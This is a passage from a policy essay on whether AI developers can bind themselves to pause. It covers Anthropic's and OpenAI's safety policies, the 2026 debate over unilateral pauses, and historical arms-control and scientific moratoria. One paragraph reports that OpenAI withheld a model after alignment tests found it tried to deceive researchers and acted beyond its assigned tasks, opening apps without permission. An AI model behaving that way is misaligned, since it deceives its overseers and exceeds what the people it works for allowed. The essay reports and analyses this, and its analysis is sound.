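The argument also depends on the worst outcome being lost money. Hobart and Huber value bubbles for making people less afraid of risk, which helps when fear would stop someone from building a useful railway. But one of their examples of a productive bubble is the Manhattan Project, where fear of what the technology might do was a good reason for caution.

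## Can one developer bind itself to stop?

A developer that expects rivalry, debt or excitement to cloud its judgement can try to bind itself with a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which it promises to halt. Such a rule is attractive mainly because people write it before the pressure comes. Its main weakness is that the same people can usually rewrite it later.

### What an early rule can do

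The developer with present bias in the earlier example planned to stop after ten of twenty steps but took fifteen. At the eleventh step, breaking the plan seemed worth 4.75, because the immediate gain was 10 and the later expected loss of 10.5 felt like only 5.25. A fine of 5 for each extra step, payable at once, would have kept the developer to its plan. It would have welcomed that fine a year earlier, when it still saw the eleventh step as a small loss. A fine due a year after each step would have needed to be almost twice as large.

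A written rule can also slow the drift in what people accept as safe, because someone has to change the rule openly. A formal restriction on launches did not prevent the Challenger disaster, because NASA's booster manager kept waiving it.

A developer that binds itself to stop can also influence its rival, depending on the game. Suppose A subjects itself to a penalty large enough to keep it from racing, and B can see this. In the assurance game, B then does best to stop as well, and each gets 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races and A gets 0, so A has no reason to bind itself. Binding itself alone therefore helps a developer only if its rival prefers mutual restraint to racing alone.

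### Do people keep to their own rules?

Simonson and Staw compared several remedies for escalation in a 1992 laboratory study. People who set a minimum target beforehand, below which they would change course, put less money into a failing choice. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. But the participants were spending an imaginary budget and had no careers to protect.

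*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reported a less encouraging result. Many managers who were asked whether to withdraw a failing new product overrode a preset rule for ending it. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked better, which fits the finding that Californian banks wrote off more bad loans after their managers changed. In the online dollar auction, most people who set themselves a limit also broke it, and they faced no penalty for doing so.

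Field trials have tested rules that do have a downside. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank that let clients lock up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 opened one. After a year, average savings among all 710 clients had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. A later follow-up found a smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant.

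Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Those who signed deposited money for six months, then took a urine test and lost the deposit to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer worked only on those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

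In an American trial, Halpern and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with plain rewards for giving up smoking. Ninety per cent of people assigned to a reward programme accepted it, but only 13.7 per cent of those assigned to a programme requiring a $150 deposit did. After six months, 15.7 per cent of the reward groups had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2 per cent of the deposit groups and 6 per cent of people given usual care. Among people who would have accepted either programme, however, the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

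So a contract with a real penalty can work well for those who sign it, but few people sign one. People who design their own contracts may also make them too weak. In another Philippine savings trial, John (2020) let clients choose the penalty for missing payments, and 55 per cent of them defaulted. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

A company that stops may lose its market to a rival, whereas a smoker who quits loses nothing to people who still smoke. Participants in these trials also could not get a deposit back by rewriting the contract, because the bank or the researchers held the money.

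### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for catastrophic risks such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. The plan matched levels of safeguards to levels of capability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British policy proposals, the company said that perhaps its most notable commitment was to pause scaling, delay new models or both whenever its capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

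From the start, the promise had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was close. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent protection.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if safety procedures fell behind capabilities |
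| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, adding that it might consider pausing in other cases |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it turned on its stricter safeguards because it could neither prove nor rule out that its models would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

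By then Anthropic had already loosened some details, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a more general argument that a model was safe. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of safeguards before it had models at that level. In May 2025, the same month it switched on the stricter safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, some of them plausible. For example, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that most of the danger came from the much larger number of outside users. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient.

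The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to meet its safety standard whatever its rivals did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had judged that the strongest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

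Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument depends on what rivals do, so the old promise had failed to settle in advance the most important question, which was whether Anthropic would pause if its rivals did not. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

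Semafor also quotes a board member who wrote against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not untie him, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic has no equivalent of this crew. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

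The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic replies that it rewrote the policy openly and before reaching the higher levels. Both descriptions are fair. But a rule has failed as a stopping rule if its author withdraws it shortly before it becomes hard to comply with, even when the author has good reasons and announces them.

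The policy still had effects while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These are Anthropic's own judgements, but they fit the evidence that individuals are most likely to keep a self-imposed rule when it doesn't require too much sacrifice.

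### The rule now in force

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. The policy's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The promised delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

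Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a developer is most tempted to continue. The second promise also gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent.

The new rules also reverse the effect of uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards when it was uncertain about a model's capabilities, but now it is released from its promises to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals. It may still pause, and it says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases, but this only describes what it currently intends.

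The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to apply, which is a serious problem for a stopping rule that depends on it.

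### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and continue to develop it only if the risk was high or lower.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy so that it may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

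The clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds less danger than the first did. The reasoning is much weaker for systems that might escape human control, because each one could cause a disaster on its own. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent.

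Keeping safeguards stronger than a rival's may not require much either. If the rival's safeguards block half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from blocking 95 per cent to blocking 60 and they would still be stronger. Most of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement that the change adds little risk, and it would have to make that judgement while losing customers to the rival.

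### Two decisions to hold back

Companies sometimes hold back without a rule that forces them to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In the tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

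This is evidence that a leading company can give up a planned product after bad test results, even in a close race. Still, OpenAI set the standard and decided for itself whether the model had met it. Its commercial interests also partly favored giving up the model, since customers have little use for an assistant that lies to them and opens apps without permission. The loss was limited too, because OpenAI gave up one model without stopping development. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

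Anthropic's decision two months later went further in one respect, because it affected training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve alignment and make its models harder to steal, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that pauses only releases can keep developing more capable models in private.

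Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, which counts against the fear that investors will always punish caution. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours of a breakthrough in Anthropic's encryption research had been spreading that weekend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on a future belief rather than a test result or date. People who have spent years building a technology may be slow to conclude that it cannot be built safely.

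### The argument over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started a dispute on the online forum LessWrong. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander uses it for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously should stop now, whether or not others will, without a plan for what happens if the race continues.

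Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone accepts, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he wants to protect what he calls Plan C, in which careful companies build up a lead, stop when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the time their lead gives them to make it safe. They release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. If the careful companies had already stopped, they would have no lead to use this way.

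The economist Nicholas Decker (2026) makes a similar case in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Monitoring and delays take money and time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to sustain them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up, and competition would push all of them towards riskier strategies. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which makes an immediate stop look less urgent. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

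Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander has attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, and invites others to join. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

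If the developer can resume later, stopping is worthwhile even when the rival is much less likely to follow. Suppose the payoffs are those of the assurance game and the rival will race unless the developer stops first. If both race, the developer gets 2. If it stops permanently, it gets 4 if the rival follows and 0 if not, so stopping is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to follow. If the developer can instead resume after losing a little time, worth 0.2, it gets 4 if the rival follows and 1.8 if not, so a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough.

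Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also replied to Alexander. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, presumes that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may fail and the world needs a fallback. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C on balance, and thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

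In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) rejects Plan C on moral grounds. He draws on Alexander's earlier argument that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest argument. Racing for a lead works equally well for anyone who believes they are the good side. Buterin therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the race, although he has only medium confidence in his argument.

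### Would others follow?

Supporters of a lone pause expect it to change what rivals and governments do. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. On this view, a sacrifice is more convincing than a statement, because a developer that secretly wants to race would be less willing to make the sacrifice.

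So far there is little evidence of how rivals would respond to a halt. Rivals copied Anthropic's framework within months, but writing a safety policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Amodei also claims that rivals adopt good practices after losing job candidates who say they chose Anthropic for its conduct. That may work for practices that attract talented staff, but a halt in training could drive them away. Anthropic's six-week delay will not test Irving's proposal, because the length of the delay depends on Anthropic's own safety work rather than on what rivals do.

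If a pause ends when nobody follows, a rival with prisoner's-dilemma preferences can wait for it to end and gain six weeks. The developer loses much less this way than it would by stopping permanently, but the rival's option to wait makes the pause less likely to succeed.

### Would a careful leader use its lead well?

Plan C works only if the leading company stops at the critical moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster by speeding up the race, but could reduce it by 10 points by stopping and using its lead to work on safety. Joining the race then reduces the total risk only if the company is more than 40 per cent likely to stop.

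Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead is close to a written version of Plan C, but its board can change that promise. The company would also have to decide near the end of a long project, when people find it especially hard to stop. Buterin's objection also applies, because several companies may each believe they are the careful one. If five companies join the race because each thinks it is the safest, at least four are wrong, and all five have sped up the race.

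Decker's point about cost still stands, because a company that is barely surviving can't afford long delays. Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the rest of the industry but also accelerates the field.

Alexander defends his position with analogies. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes these analogies and answers with cases in which the better side's own project is deadly. In one, a safety company starts to build a doomsday device because it is more responsible than its competitor.

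Which set of analogies fits better depends on whether careful developers can make a superintelligent AI safe. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and they may deter an attack. But if building a superintelligent AI is itself likely to cause the disaster, a careful developer's system is closer to a second doomsday device than to a deterrent. If careful developers can make such a system safe, Alexander's comparison is the better one.

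### Acting on unclear evidence

A conditional commitment, like the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949, seems to avoid the danger of stopping alone. Alexander treats it as easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. Irving disagrees, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which he thinks companies seldom do.

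Small differences in the reliability of evidence can reverse the right decision. In the assurance game, a developer should stop if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival has stopped. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent sure, and outside observers recognise that a rival has stopped 90 per cent of the time. If they mistakenly believe that a rival training in secret has stopped 30 per cent of the time, their report that the rival has stopped makes the developer 75 per cent sure, and it should stop. If they make that mistake 50 per cent of the time, the same report makes the developer only 64 per cent sure, and it should continue.

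Governments and companies often respond to unclear evidence about a rival by speeding up, because racing usually looks like the cautious choice. American officials built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, and AI executives justify enormous investments by citing the danger of falling behind.

Irving's pause leaves this problem in place, since the company still has to judge whether others have followed before it decides whether to resume. But the company pauses first, which gives its rival something to respond to. If two companies instead each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises and go on racing forever.

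## When have rivals stopped together?

Governments have sometimes avoided this problem by accepting a limit that starts for all of them at the same time, and scientists have occasionally done the same without a treaty. The six attempts described here had very different results. For example, nearly every country has given up most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Soviet Union, however, helped to write a ban on biological weapons and then secretly broke it.

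### Battleships

Soon after the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race to build battleships. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed a plan that, according to the US Navy, would have added more than 50 first-line ships to the American fleet and taken it past Britain's. Instead the three countries met in Washington with France and Italy, and in February 1922 all five signed a treaty. One of their stated aims was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

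The five countries agreed to build almost no large warships for ten years and to scrap many that they had. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. In a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, they agreed not to start any replacements before the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

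No inspectors checked compliance, but governments had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how big it would be. Battleships also took years to build, in yards that foreigners could watch. A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and Italy built cruisers more than a tenth heavier than the treaty allowed.

Japan gained more from the treaty than many of its naval officers thought. When the talks began, it had 55 per cent as many large warships as the United States but only 18 per cent of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The treaty allowed it 60 per cent of American tonnage, a ratio it could hardly have maintained in an open race. But officers who expected a war with the United States resented having a lower limit than the American one. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two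 years later, nearly fifteen years after the signing.

Meanwhile, navies had begun competing in smaller ships. The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many cruisers at or near the maximum of 10,000 tons. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the limits, and Japan designed one to qualify for this exemption. The London treaty closed some of these gaps, but France and Italy did not accept its limits on cruisers.

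### Nuclear tests and missiles

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed a ban on underground tests, which are harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three, so the three countries banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance.

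The three countries have kept to this ban, which is still in force, but they continued testing underground. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,050 nuclear tests were underground, most of them after 1963. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A 1996 treaty that would ban all tests has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Most countries have still behaved as though it were in force. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea carried out confirmed tests over the next 25 years.

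The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles in 1972, when they froze the number of launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. But the freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile. Later limits on warheads depended on inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 medium-range missiles and opened their bases to each other. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

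The last agreement of this kind, New START, took effect in 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, however, mentions reports that the two governments had agreed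 to keep talking.

*After New START* (2026) describes this as the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries have had no binding limits on their strategic forces. But in some of the earlier years, the limits were political promises rather than legal obligations. A treaty signed in 1979 never entered into force, yet both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

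The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. Three years later it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in sponsoring a convention that bans countries from developing, producing or storing them. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

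The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the truth until 1992.

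The Soviet leaders may have had prisoner's-dilemma preferences, in which case cheating was more attractive because their rival had already disarmed. Only a penalty or a high chance of exposure would then have made a difference. Or they may have wanted mutual restraint but assumed that the Americans were also continuing in secret, as some Soviet officials seem to have believed. In that case, inspections of American laboratories might have helped.

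### Gene splicing at Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease or cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, although their laboratories were competing for discoveries.

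About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the general pause with guidelines that matched safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and they advised against the most dangerous experiments. According to ORF Middle East, these guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories use around the world.

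The full pause had therefore lasted only about seven months. The rules that followed were closer to pacing, and the NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested the work was safer than people had feared. Funders could enforce the rules on scientists who needed their grants, but those scientists were still under pressure to compete. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that the NIH had not yet approved for such work.

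### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans, but they destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. All 198 parties report their production and trade, and rich countries pay for much of the phase-out in poorer ones.

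Parties also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside. If members make up 80 per cent of the world market, an outsider can sell to only the remaining 20 per cent, so each new member gives the countries still outside more reason to join. The rule is therefore a commitment device as well as a penalty for staying out.

Scientists can check total emissions by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The breach went undiscovered for years, but a few years of extra emissions could only delay the ozone layer's recovery.

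Companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals, so the ban cost them much less. The substitutes included hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to reduce their use.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and viruses and most antibiotics might not work against it, so it could cause infections that nothing stops. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal Science that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

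Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves, and as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the scientists who issued the warning believe no researchers are now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland (2026) found no sign of one in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could make it easier for governments to act later.

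The strongest official step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal falls under the ban, and a review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. The government can only encourage institutions that receive no federal funds to take equivalent precautions, and it acknowledges that stopping all American research of this kind would need new legislation.

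Scientists disagree about where the limit should lie. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help make drugs but would also bring mirror bacteria closer. Sebastian Oehm, a biochemist who helped write a later warning, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* against drawing the line just before disaster, because even a small breach would then endanger the world. This is another case of the uncertain-threshold problem, but here researchers can choose a visible milestone well short of the danger.

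Others doubt the danger. In the same article, the biochemist David Perrin says that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. Detection is also unresolved. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, but a test for the organism would not reveal a laboratory still trying to make one.

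### Comparing the cases

The table gives the nuclear agreements two rows because the test ban and the missile limits turned out so differently.

| Case | Clarity of the limit | Ease of detecting a breach | Parties | Value given up | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | High | Easy for numbers, harder for weight | 5 | High military value | Cruisers, carriers and submarines |
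| 1963 test ban | High | Easy | 3 at first, later over 120 | Moderate military value | Underground tests |
| US–Soviet missile limits | High for launchers | Easy for launchers, harder for warheads | 2 | High, but each side could still retaliate | Weapons outside the limits |
| Biological weapons | Clear in principle, blurred in laboratories | Very hard | Nearly 190 | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for a few states |
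| Asilomar | Detailed, but based on guesses about risk | Moderate, through grants and publications | Individual scientists, then funders | Some delay to valuable research | Safer versions of the experiments |
| Montreal Protocol | High | Easy in total, slow to trace | 198 | Moderate commercial value | New chemicals |
| Mirror bacteria | Clear for the organism, disputed for earlier steps | Hard | No formal agreement | Very little | Chemical synthesis |

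The number of parties does not explain much about how long an agreement lasts. The Montreal Protocol, with 198 parties, has outlasted every missile treaty between two. But the table leaves out how much harm a single breach can do, which varies a great deal. One factory making CFCs does a little damage to the ozone layer, whereas one laboratory that released a mirror bacterium could cause the whole catastrophe. An agreement that 99 per cent of countries keep would therefore do most of what is needed to protect the ozone layer, but might not prevent a mirror-bacterium catastrophe at all.

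### Did anyone want what they gave up?

Two years of restraint over mirror life is weak evidence of how rivals would treat a profitable product, because they give up little by not building it. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could probably make enough useful mirror molecules without it. The document also puts the ability to create such life at least a decade away.

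Even the Washington treaty may be only part of the reason the battleships were never built. American voters had turned against Wilson's programme by 1920, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes the race as financially unsustainable. Without a treaty, the United States would probably have built more ships than it did, but not all that Wilson wanted.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how often societies turn down things they want. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, human cloning and the experiments discussed at Asilomar. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace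 concludes that the economic forces behind new technologies are weaker than most people suppose, and that stigma or a shared understanding of the danger can often bring about coordination without a treaty.

AI Impacts has looked for stricter examples, which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group has studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and biological weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

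AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mainly questions whether the developers in its cases would have gained much. Faster trials of a Covid vaccine could have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier. The cases also differ from a race, because a country that refuses nuclear power pays more for electricity but does not give its neighbour a decisive advantage. They therefore show that societies resist tempting technologies, but not that rivals do so when the other side might win.

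The Soviet biological weapons programme is the harder test, because it involved a military rival and had a good chance of staying secret. AI Impacts accepts that governments will break strong norms if they think they can get away with it, and gives this programme as the best example. Grace includes biological weapons in her list but wonders whether they are not useful. If so, the example is weak because most countries gave up nothing by renouncing them. It is also weak if they are useful, because the one country that cheated on a vast scale was one of the two whose restraint mattered most.

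Still, the Soviet case doesn't refute Grace's broader argument. Most countries did forgo biological weapons, and Grace defends slowing a technology as well as banning it completely. She complains that people dismiss any rule that would not stop every dangerous project. That complaint is fair when the danger grows with the number of projects, as with CFCs, but much weaker when a single secret project could cause the disaster.

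### Counting the attempts that nobody made

Lists of historical cases can also understate or overstate how often restraint occurs. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because we remember the weapons that states built better than the plans they abandoned. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more study. Some look doubtful, such as his claim that early electric cars declined because petrol cars had a more masculine image. The electric cars' weak batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

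A list like this leaves out cases where no government tried to hold back. Suppose a historian finds 30 agreements to limit dangerous technologies, of which 20 held, so the success rate seems to be two thirds. If there were another 170 dangerous technologies for which no government proposed a limit, rivals stopped together in only 10 per cent of cases. The hydrogen bomb belongs among the 170, because the United States never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested. The higher rate applies to governments that have already signed an agreement, while the lower one is more relevant to predicting whether governments that have not yet signed one will stop together.

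### What the lasting limits had in common

The two most durable limits in the table are the 1963 test ban and the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, outsiders could detect a serious breach from the air, without permission from the country responsible, and the parties could get much of what they wanted in another way. Outsiders could not detect serious breaches of the biological weapons ban like this, and it failed where the stakes were highest.

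Rivals find a limit easier to keep when they have a substitute for what it bans, but the substitute can defeat the limit's purpose even if everyone complies. Moving nuclear tests underground spared people from fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Adding warheads to a fixed number of missiles was worse, because it made the arsenals more dangerous while both sides kept their promises.

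How much timing matters is less clear. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an online essay, argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread once the designs and skills exist. The case of mirror bacteria may eventually support this. But governments agreed to limit CFCs after they had been on sale for more than fifty years, and that became the most successful of the six cases.

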